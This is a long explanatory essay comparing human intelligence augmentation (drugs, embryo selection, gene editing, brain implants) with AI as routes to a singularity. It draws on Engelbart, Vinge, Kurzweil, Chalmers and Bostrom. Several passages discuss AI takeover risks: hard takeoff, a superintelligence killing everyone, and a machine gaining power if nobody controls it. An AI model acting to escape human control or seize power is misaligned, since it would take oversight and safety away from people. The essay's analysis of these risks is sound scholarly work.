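Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. It is easy to check whether a program works, so improvements would be easy to detect. More importantly, augmentation researchers have to write programs themselves. A team of four to six people would build tools to help with their own programming, then use those tools to build the next ones. He thought this research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely". In a later talk, Engelbart recalled that he first used the word "bootstrapping" for feeding a laboratory's output back into its own work.

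He complained that most people expected only a "one-pass improvement", in which someone gets a computer and works faster. He expected the gains to build on one another. Better ways of displaying and rearranging symbols would help people form better concepts. They could then use those concepts to organise more powerful procedures, including ones for handling symbols, that would previously have been too complicated to devise.

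This is recursive improvement in the full sense. It also fits Chalmers's definition, which does not require the intelligent systems to be machines. Whether it could cause an explosion depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, which is Yudkowsky's threshold.

Engelbart had no measurements that could settle this. In a fictional demonstration in his report, a researcher called Joe says that three augmented people are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without computers. Engelbart's real laboratory is better evidence. *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, published by his admirers, credits it with hyperlinked, networked and collaborative computing, which he showed to the public in 1968. These were remarkable results for a few years' work, and bootstrapping probably helped. But they did not set off a runaway, and according to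 the same guide, the rest of the world fell far short of his vision.

The economist Robin Hanson gave a likely explanation in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He argued, as Thorstad later did, that progress gets harder once people have made the easiest improvements. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so an extra year of schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because design problems got harder as engineers got better. Hanson added that a single gain in thinking speed should cause a single jump in economic output, but need not make the economy grow faster afterwards.

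His strongest example is the engineers, who used computers to design better computers, much as Engelbart had recommended. This feedback may well have been necessary to sustain Moore's law, but it produced steady exponential growth, whereas an explosion requires the growth rate to increase. The objection is stronger against augmentation than against AI, because augmentation gives better tools to a population of designers that grows slowly.

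Enhancing the brain might remove that limit. *The Biointelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher David Pearce, describes people editing their own genes and enlarging their brains, then using their improved brains to design further changes. Leaving aside how large the gains could be, this loop would be slow if each step had to wait for children to grow up. If intelligence rose by 10% per generation, with 25 years between generations, it would take about 180 years to double. An AI that gained 10% every three months would take less than two years. Editing the brains of adults would shorten the wait, although researchers would still need time to find out whether the changes had worked.

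### Vinge's easier road

Vinge was more hopeful about the human route. Vinge wrote in 1993 that augmentation was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He gave the argument in two sentences, which one can expand into three premises:

- Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.
- Building on an existing solution is easier than starting afresh.
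- To build a machine mind afresh, we would first have to work out what we are.

He also mentioned biological precedents. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are a major force in evolution.

The premise about evolution is true in that our brains work, but a working solution may still be hard to improve. Reproduction works, for example, but Chalmers cites it as a method that is hard to extend. A surgeon or geneticist who wants to improve a brain has to alter an organ that nobody designed to be upgraded.

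Vinge's discussion of brain interfaces suggests that deep augmentation would also require us to learn a good deal about how our brains work. He thought a link of 100 bits per second was feasible, because the brain could learn to use electrodes that surgeons had placed only roughly. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new pathway to an adult brain would be so much harder that he suggested letting the connection grow with the brain in the embryo, starting with animals.

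Screens and keyboards avoid this problem. Engelbart said his research did not have to wait for an understanding of mental processes, because experiments could show which tools helped. However, these tools barely change the brain's own speed and memory. The easy kind of augmentation changes the mind least, so one can't assume it leads all the way to superhuman minds.

Machine learning has largely refuted the third premise. Developers choose a learning procedure that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs fit the training data, without starting from a theory of the mind. Researchers still cannot fully explain how the resulting systems work. Vinge came close to foreseeing this. Elsewhere in the same essay, he imagined that researchers whose machine had unexpectedly woken up would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

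The premise about building on existing solutions has held up better, but it no longer favours augmentation. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, such as books and web pages, so their developers also build on what human minds have already worked out, without attaching anything to a brain.

The argument is still right that augmentation was easier to begin. Word processors and search engines were useful decades before machines could write a competent essay. Whether augmentation can take people beyond human-level intelligence is a separate question.

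### The limits of a biological core

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that we will probably have to give up our "biological core" entirely in the long run to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems. We might replace parts of the brain gradually, or scan it into a computer and enhance the copy. Either route would probably produce a non-biological system.

An enhanced human mind still relies on a living brain, which limits how it can be redesigned as well as how fast it can think. Programmers can change software, test it on a thousand copies and restore the old version if the new one fails, but nobody can do this with a brain. Licklider's diary illustrates the limit on speed, because once the computer does all the preparation, the person's own thinking sets the pace. A machine that can also do the thinking is not limited to that pace.

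Vinge (2010), in notes for a conference talk, agreed that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs". He also paraphrased the novelist David Brin, who imagined a person joined to a computer as an extra layer of brain. The computer provides processing power that engineers can keep increasing, and the organic part provides desires and goals. If only the computer grows, the combination becomes almost entirely machine.

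These remarks are compatible with what he wrote in 1993, since the approach that is easiest to start may not be the one that goes furthest. He also thought ordinary humans would still be useful after the singularity. In his view, machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things, and even a superhuman civilisation could suffer a disaster, so it would be wise to keep people as an "all-purpose backup".

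Someone who defines the singularity by human enhancement can accept that there is a limit to how far biological brains can be improved. On this view, it matters that existing people become the superhuman minds, even if those minds are eventually no longer biological.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil takes roughly this position. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and the singularity coincides with the fifth, in which human technology merges with human intelligence. In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), tiny devices in the brain would connect it to artificial neurons in distant computers, eventually giving people millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He calls this expansion of our own minds the singularity.

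He therefore needs two dates. He expects human-level AI in 2029, when he predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. That gives the world a machine equal to a person, but it does not make anyone more intelligent. He puts the singularity in 2045, a date he kept in the 2024 book, and derives it from the price of computing:

| Date | What Kurzweil predicted in 2005 |
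|---|---|
| Around 2020 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test |
| Early 2030s | Non-biological computing exceeds the capacity of all living human brains |
| 2045 | The non-biological intelligence created each year is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 |

The last figure is based on the assumptions that $1,000 will then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, enough for ten billion brains, and that the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year, a billion times as much. Kurzweil thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly by the early 2030s, so he does not date the singularity to that period.

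For the forecast to hold, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double about every nine months, rising from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ calculations per second in 25 years. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would multiply it by only about 6,000 over the same period. Kurzweil expects growth to speed up because progress attracts more money and provides better tools, but Hanson's objection applies here too.

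The calculation also concerns only computers, so the merger of computers with brains is a separate prediction with its own difficulties. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for the devices to move through, and that our understanding of the brain grows much more slowly than our data about it. If Kurzweil is right about computers but wrong about the devices, the world in 2045 will have enormously powerful machines and unenhanced people. Good would presumably say that the intelligence explosion had happened, but by Kurzweil's definition the singularity would not yet have occurred.

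### Is the human route safer?

Many people prefer augmentation because it seems less dangerous. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) argued for it by considering how suddenly superhuman intelligence might arrive. The transition takes years in a soft takeoff but perhaps less than 100 hours in a hard one, with no obvious warning, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Augmentation might not slow the transition, but it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and could give people some chance to think about what was happening and influence it. Together with the internet, it could also let a very large number of people follow events and give advice.

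This is a reasonable argument for better tools, but it works only while people can keep up. A team that waits for its human members to understand every step will be slower than a team that doesn't, and the gap will widen as the machines improve. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a compelling advantage that banning it merely ensures someone else gets it first. By the same reasoning, competition would push companies and armies to remove the slow human from the system, which would also remove the safety that the human was supposed to provide.

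Enhanced people might also be dangerous. Vinge had hoped that augmentation would be clearly safer than artificial intelligence, but concluded that he could not be sure. Enhancing individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that we evolved over millions of years to treat competition as a matter of life and death, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. In Vinge's 2005 paraphrase, his friend Mike Gannis said that we carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in our brains, and that if people are going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed, except about trusting only Gannis to go first.

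The objection shows that human origins don't guarantee good behaviour, but not that machines would behave better, since a machine without our aggression could still have other harmful goals. People at least have long experience of restraining other people. But that experience comes from dealing with rivals of roughly equal ability, so it might help little against someone far more intelligent.

How long an elite lasted would depend on how fast the technology spread. In the 1980s, Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had one. By the late 1990s a sizeable share of the population did, and owning one was no longer much of a status symbol. Intelligence augmentation may spread less evenly because, unlike a phone, it helps its users invent the next version. The first users in Engelbart's loop would therefore have an advantage, and could stay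 ahead if they kept their improvements to themselves.

Vinge's remedies were to encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military work, and to let as many people as possible benefit. He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and that technology could draw on it step by step. These remedies suit software and interfaces better than brain surgery, because companies can copy software and interfaces cheaply.

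By 2010 Vinge was describing augmentation as a path that many enthusiasts regard as "safe and comforting", because people who are becoming smarter themselves might find the singularity no harder to navigate than earlier revolutions. He did not think abrupt, extreme augmentation would be especially safe, given how bloody-minded humans are, but he pointed out that it could be gradual. The argument that augmentation is safe is therefore strongest for slow, widely shared improvements in tools, which are also the least likely to produce a superhuman mind before AI research does.

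## How far drugs, genetic selection and brain implants can raise human intelligence

Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a person, their tools and their training. Gains from changes to the brain are easier to attribute to the person. If someone took a pill and then, without a computer, solved problems they could not solve the day before, most people would agree that the person had become more intelligent, at least while the pill was working. The human route to a singularity also depends on how large such gains can be.

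### Drugs

Some healthy people try to think better by taking drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, which keeps people awake. Researchers often express a drug's effect as *d*, the average score with the drug minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of enhancement in healthy people, cites a *d* of 1.4 for methylphenidate from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier trials. An effect of that size on an IQ test would add 21 points, lifting an average person above about 92% of the population.

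However, the trials did not measure IQ. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the pooled trials of methylphenidate showed some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society* adds that methylphenidate and amphetamine help learning mainly when researchers test people after a delay, so the drugs probably help the brain store what it has already taken in. That could be useful before an exam but would do much less for a scientist stuck on an unsolved problem.

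*Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine are no more effective than computer training, physical exercise and sleep. The public nonetheless sees drugs as a fundamentally different kind of enhancement.

Evolution gives us a reason to expect small effects from drugs. If a slight change in brain chemistry made people much cleverer without any drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. The argument has exceptions, because a change that used too much energy for our ancestors might be practical for people with plenty of food. But a drug works for a few hours on the brain a person already has, and none of these results suggests that a drug could make anyone more intelligent than the most intelligent humans.

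### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to implant. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked whether selecting embryos for intelligence this way would have a minor or a major effect.

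One can estimate the average gain from three quantities:

gain = E(n) × σ × r

Here E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The symbol σ is the spread of genetic values among siblings, in IQ points, and r is the correlation between the score and those values.

The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the variance is 15² = 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and about half of the genetic part separates full siblings while the rest lies between families, the genetic variance among siblings is about 225 × ½ × ½ = 56.25. Its square root, σ, is about 7.5 points. For ten embryos E(n) is 1.54, so a perfect score would produce an average gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points, over picking an embryo at random.

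| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 7.3 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because exceptional embryos are rare. In the film *Gattaca*, a geneticist shows two parents four embryos and says that they could conceive naturally a thousand times without getting such a result. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* infers that he can't be choosing from four typical embryos, which fits the formula. Even if the genetic score predicted perfectly, the best of four embryos would gain about 8 points, compared with 24 for the best of a thousand.

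No real score is perfect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis on gwern.net, puts the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten, even if researchers knew the effect of every common variant exactly, because the common variants these scores use explain about a third of the variance in intelligence test results (an r of about 0.8 in the formula above). If a score explained only 5% of the variance, r would be about 0.3 and the gain between three and four points.

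Even this is probably too generous. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* notes that scores work less well among family members than in the general population. One reason is that a score can pick up differences in upbringing or ancestry that correlate with certain genes. These differences help it distinguish between strangers, but not between embryos from the same parents, which would share them. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, scores also predict best in populations that resemble the one whose DNA researchers used to build them.

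The calculation also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. If it fails to implant and the couple use their second choice, the maximum average gain from ten embryos drops from 11.5 points to about 7.5. Even a genetic score that captured every genetic effect would leave half of the variance unexplained. Children's IQs would therefore vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of more than 10 points, and many selected children would score below an unselected sibling.

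Most of the independent research on embryo selection concerns disease. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) modelled how much risk parents could avoid. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on that work, concluded that screening against traits that depend on many genes would have few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation*, a study of breast cancer, compared choosing embryos by genetic score with choosing them by ordinary embryo quality. The two choices typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, with unknown consequences for the child's health, and the study advises against routine use. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* treats prohibition as a serious option. These papers don't measure the effect on intelligence, but the small differences between siblings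 limit selection for any trait.

A gain of a few points could still matter if many parents chose it, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Among children whose parents had chosen the best of ten embryos using a perfectly accurate genetic score, it would be about one in 135. A country that did this for a whole generation would have roughly five times as many people at that level and might well produce more science, though these people would be no more intelligent than some who already exist.

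### Editing genes

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce. Gene editing could in principle put every favourable variant into one embryo, so the number of embryos would no longer be a limit.

Raising intelligence by gene editing is difficult because no single variant has much effect. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* linked 148 regions of the genome to general cognitive ability, and there are certainly more. If we assume for illustration that a typical edit adds a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would take 100 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of working without doing harm, all 100 would succeed only 37% of the time.

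Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, not just which ones predict it. A variant may predict intelligence only because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects the brain. This matters little when selecting embryos, which usually have both variants or neither, but editing only the first would achieve nothing. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up in someone with hundreds more favourable variants than any human has had, because researchers can only study the genes of people who exist.

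### What implants do for patients

Brain-computer interfaces have advanced much faster than drugs or genetic selection. These devices record the activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands or words. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic from Arizona, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded. A robot sewed threads with electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Vance's *The Merge* calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". Before the operation, Arbaugh had to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but he has since been able to move a cursor and play chess by thinking.

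Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable interface. The trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has approved only the trial, and that the implant remains experimental. The implant doesn't cure ALS or restore natural movement or speech.

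Other implants turn attempted speech into words. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a patient with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of the words wrong. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company had not published a full paper or said whether 75 was an average or a peak. In 2023 a patient in a Stanford study had already reached 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of the words wrong, and a patient at the University of California, San Francisco had reached 78.

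A patient at the University of California, Davis has provided better evidence of everyday usefulness. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the patient works full time and now runs the implant without researchers' help. In September, Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had chatted with her grandchildren on the phone.

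Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of two participants typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers. Smithsonian Magazine describes this as almost as fast as an able-bodied person of the same age.

To compare these speeds, one can convert them into bits. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. At five characters a word, 60 words a minute is therefore about 5 bits per second. The table ignores errors, which would lower the patients' figures somewhat.

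| Activity | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Speech implant, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist, using hands | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration, using the voice | 160 | 13 |

For someone who can't speak, a brain implant that produces 75 words a minute is a large improvement, but that is only about half the speed of a healthy person's speech. So far, these implants partly restore an ability lost to illness or injury.

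The exception is cursor control, where several Neuralink participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically reach with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By October the record was 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink says is better than most people without a motor impairment can do (Jin, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, 2026).

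So an implant has already taken some people beyond the normal range on one task. But the task is pointing at things. The physicist Stephen Hawking composed his sentences at a few words a minute for much of his career, and nobody concluded that he was slow-witted. A device that had let him type faster would have saved him a great deal of time without making him a better physicist. (It might have helped indirectly, since people often think by writing things down.)

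### Ten bits per second

Musk hopes brain implants will do much more than let people move a cursor faster. Scientific American reports that he regards the slowness of speech and writing as a "bandwidth problem" that a direct link between brain and computer would solve. This assumes that people form thoughts faster than they can say or write them.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that the brain itself is slow. It estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although our senses take in around a billion. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. When someone types, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder does not. An advanced typist types ten characters a second, at about one bit each.

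People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded provide a test of whether finger movement limits the typist's speed. They first study the cube, then cover their eyes and turn it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and a champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Both were mostly looking and remembering, yet they were hardly faster than the typist.

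The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from 5 for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. They calculate 13 for ordinary narration by counting words as in the typing example, but they also list a study of 17 languages that found 39 for speech. The estimate for speech presumably depends on how much of a sentence one treats as predictable. Still, a factor of five is tiny compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between the information rates of behaviour and the senses.

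Critics have asked what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which sells the idea of fast interfaces, has calculated what it takes to describe a person's posture. With 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and ten updates a second, the total is

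14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This is a good reason to want many electrodes in a device that controls a robotic body. We can infer much less from it about thought, because someone walking to the door doesn't choose the angle of each ankle ten times a second, and most of those bits follow from the single decision to walk there.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three quantities that are often confused in discussions of bandwidth: how many signals the hardware can record, how much information software can extract from them, and how fast a person can select and confirm what they mean. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its device, but that benchmark measures the equipment, and a person using it would still have to decide what to say. More electrodes can also pick up words that someone is only reading, imagining or trying not to say. Broadcasting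 all of them would raise the data rate but make communication much worse.

Jiang concedes that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that behavioural experiments can't detect, though its speed is an open empirical question. Better prediction could also save the user some choices, as when a phone completes a half-typed word. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first and strongly diminishing returns later.

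The same problem applies to information entering the brain. If a person can absorb a few dozen bits per second by reading, sending an AI's answer straight to the brain would not by itself help them understand it faster. Jiang argues that skills are even harder to transfer, because one pianist's brain activity would have to fit another's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, which all develop together through practice. Kurzweil's merger would avoid some of these difficulties by adding artificial neurons that do part of the thinking, but no implant in the trials described here attempts that.

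Surgery is another obstacle for healthy people, since few would accept a brain operation to move a cursor slightly faster. Some companies are therefore trying to read the brain from outside the skull. Bridge Neurotech, for example, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 for an ultrasound interface that needs no operation (Constantin, 2026, *'The pieces are finally in place'*). Such a device would be easier to sell, but it would face the same limits on how fast its users can think.

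### Human generations and AI models

Embryo selection would be a slow way to produce people who could invent better enhancements. A child conceived in 2027 might finish a doctorate in genetics around 2055. In that time, a company that took about three months to train each leading AI model could train more than a hundred in sequence, applying what its researchers learned from each model to the next.

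The enhanced geneticist may also have little left to improve by the time she starts work. Even a perfect polygenic score would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to only 11.5 points. She could double that gain by using more embryos, but would need about a hundred times as many.

Parents could select again in every generation. Nine generations at the maximum gain would add about 100 IQ points in 225 years, if testers kept the original norms and the variation among siblings did not run out. This growth would be steady and would happen even if nobody got better at selecting embryos, so it doesn't need the feedback that defines an intelligence explosion.

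Scientists might shorten the process if they learned to grow human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. They could then run several generations of selection in a laboratory before any child was born. This could raise intelligence by a very large amount, though the genetic scores used for selection might stop predicting intelligence in embryos so different from the people whose DNA the scores were based on. The children would still need 20 or 30 years to grow up before they could contribute to the next increase.

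Implants have a much shorter improvement cycle, because engineers can update the software without another operation. Neuralink has trained an AI model on data from over 50,000 hours of implant use. Jin reports that the company's decoders can now stay accurate for weeks instead of days, and that some participants calibrate theirs for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. This is real feedback, since current users help improve future devices, but it improves the software that reads the brain without changing the user's own reasoning.

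### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Because enhancement is slower, it will almost certainly lose a race against AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore agree to stop its development. They favour using the time gained to make people more intelligent, in the hope that enhanced researchers could work out how to make superintelligence safe, which they think is too hard for today's researchers.

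Under this plan, the enhanced researchers would have to be better than we are at judging whether a design is safe, including their own designs, but they wouldn't have to be as clever as a superintelligence. The plan also starts with minds that already have human motives, whereas nobody knows how to give a machine goals that are reliably good. Vinge's worry about what enhanced humans might do to everyone else weakens this advantage, but many people would still prefer that risk to extinction.

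A halt would delay any medicines and other discoveries that more capable AI might bring. Whether the plan is worth that delay depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to be deadly.

The plan also faces difficulties that don't depend on this estimate. A halt that relied on embryo selection would have to last until at least the 2050s, through many changes of government in every country with enough computers to break it. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, breaking the halt would cost less every year. Enhancing adults would take less time, but the drugs are weak and the implants have so far mainly restored lost abilities.

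The likely gains may also be too small. If IQ scores worldwide follow a bell curve, about 11 million living people already score above 145. Choosing the best of ten embryos for 100,000 families, using a perfect genetic score for intelligence, would add about 600 more. Persuading a few thousand of the 11 million to work on AI safety would be far quicker. Supporters can answer that people at that level have not been enough, and that the plan needs people well beyond it. That would require large-scale gene editing or repeated embryo selection in the laboratory, and nobody has shown either to be safe for children.

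A halt to AI development might even slow the enhancement it was meant to allow time for. The decoders in brain implants are AI, and researchers would probably want AI to help them work out what thousands of genetic variants do. Governments could allow these narrow systems and ban only the most general ones, but they would have to agree on a limit and keep revising it as the permitted systems improved.

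## Definitions that accept either route, and cases that are hard to classify

Several well-known definitions of the singularity require greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a machine, an enhanced person or a combination of the two. They don't depend on whether people or machines become superhuman first, but the plan to enhance researchers before building superintelligence assumes that this order matters a great deal.

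### Definitions by result

In 1993 Vinge wrote that technology would cause the singularity by creating "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". An entity can be a person or a machine. A child who happened to be born cleverer than anyone before would not count, though, because technology would not have created that intelligence.

Vinge named four ways in which the singularity might happen. Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity* quotes a later list, from 2008, of five scenarios.

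| Route in 1993 | Name in 2008 | Who or what becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | AI | A machine |
| Interfaces so intimate that users can count as superhuman | Intelligence amplification | A person with a computer |
| Biology improves the natural human intellect | Biomedical | A person |
| Large networks and their users "wake up" | Internet | People and machines together |
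| – | Digital Gaia | A network of embedded microprocessors |

Gizmodo reports that Vinge thought any of the five possibilities could happen by 2030. His 1993 wording required a network to "wake up", but his 2008 wording is easier to satisfy because the network only has to be effective enough for people to consider it a superhuman being. Vinge also attributed the superhuman intelligence to the user of an intimate interface, whereas Engelbart attributed it to the whole system of user, tools and training.

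Vinge was more confident that one of the routes would succeed because there were several. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.7⁴). But he pointed out that every route except biology depends on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would drop to 51% (1 − 0.7²).

Several routes might also succeed at once. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, compared this possibility with the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago. In that case, the singularity could not be attributed to a single kind of intelligence.

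Sandberg quotes an even shorter definition from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute): "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". A longer statement, which *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces, gives three possible methods: enhancing the human brain, linking it directly to computers, and AI.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as a kind of mind, not an event. It must be much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. Companies don't qualify because they are not intellects. Bostrom does not mention enhanced people, but his definition would include them if they were intelligent enough.

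That condition is hard for a person to meet. Someone slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive would satisfy the Singularity Institute's definition but not Bostrom's. An enhanced mathematician who outclassed all others but had ordinary social skills would also fall short of Bostrom's definition. Drugs, embryo selection and implants can do little so far, so his definition favours machines in practice, even though it doesn't restrict what the intellect is made of.

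### Chalmers's two stipulations

Enhanced people create two problems for definitions of the singularity based on greater-than-human intelligence. First, they are still human, so in one sense their intelligence can't be greater than human. Second, test norms can shift. If a treatment raised everyone's intelligence by the equivalent of 100 IQ points, testers would eventually reset the average to 100, and the gain would no longer show in the scores. Chalmers avoids both problems by defining "human" intelligence by current human standards, so improvements in people can count as progress beyond the human level.

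The other problem is whether an argument about artificial intelligence should include enhanced people. Chalmers stipulates that it should if their thinking relies on non-biological parts, such as brain implants or technology that has become an extension of the mind. As a rough criterion, he treats anything based on DNA as biological. A person with a sufficiently powerful implant therefore counts as an AI+, his term for an artificial system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

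This has odd results. Two sisters could be equally intelligent, and far more so than anyone alive today, one because of an implant and the other because of gene editing. The first would be an AI+, but Chalmers doesn't settle how to classify the second, whose brain is entirely biological. A person of average intelligence whose memory relied on a chip would also count as an AI, though hardly anyone would use the term that way.

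Chalmers stipulates his definitions rather than describing ordinary usage. An intelligence explosion could start with enhanced people or with machines, and his definitions let him use one argument for both. They are less useful for someone who wants to know whether the resulting superintelligent beings would be people.

### Is the disagreement only about routes?

If the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, supporters of AI and supporters of augmentation arguably agree about what it is. They disagree about whether it will come from training better models or from improving people. Chalmers uses similarly neutral language in his 2012 reply, where each generation of "intelligent systems" creates more intelligent ones.

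Critics can reply that the two routes would have different outcomes. They differ in speed, since AI developers can train many models in the time it takes one enhanced child to grow up. They also differ in who gains power. Enhancement gives an advantage first to the people who receive it, while AI gives one to whoever controls the machine, or to the machine itself if nobody controls it.

The routes also affect human survival differently. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world of much more intelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. Integration is part of the enhancement route, but if superintelligent machines come first, it has to happen afterwards, and only if it suits the goals of the machines or their owners.

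Chalmers separates "human-based" AI, which comes from extending or copying people, from AI that people design from scratch. A human-based system would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, and we understand the imperfections of those values fairly well. A designed system might value scientific progress and be indifferent to human existence, in which case he would not expect people to survive in the long run. He sees much in favor of the human-based route from the standpoint of human self-interest. He is less sure that it is morally better, because someone could argue for creating a superior species instead.

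But the human route does not guarantee that anyone recognisably human will remain. Vinge argued that a mind with a fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". To live that long, a mind would have to keep growing, and it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. The critics' point about continuity is therefore strongest early on, before enhancement has changed people much.

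The argument that the dispute is only about routes is sound as a point about definitions. Someone who wants to know when superhuman minds will make ordinary forecasting useless can largely ignore where those minds come from. But the route matters to anyone deciding which research to fund or ban, who also needs a way to tell an augmented human from a machine that merely has a human attached.

Three tests seem promising:

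- **Contribution:** a human-machine pair does better than the machine would alone. The difference between the two scores is the human contribution.
- **Goals:** the human decides what the pair is trying to achieve.
- **Persistence:** the person who existed before the augmentation still exists afterwards.

### Chess and the human contribution

Chess is a good way to try the contribution test, because people and machines play by the same rules and every game has a clear result. In 1993, Vinge suggested that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he wanted to know whether a person could use that power "to get something even better". He hoped these events would help research on augmentation as much as computer entrants had helped research on AI.

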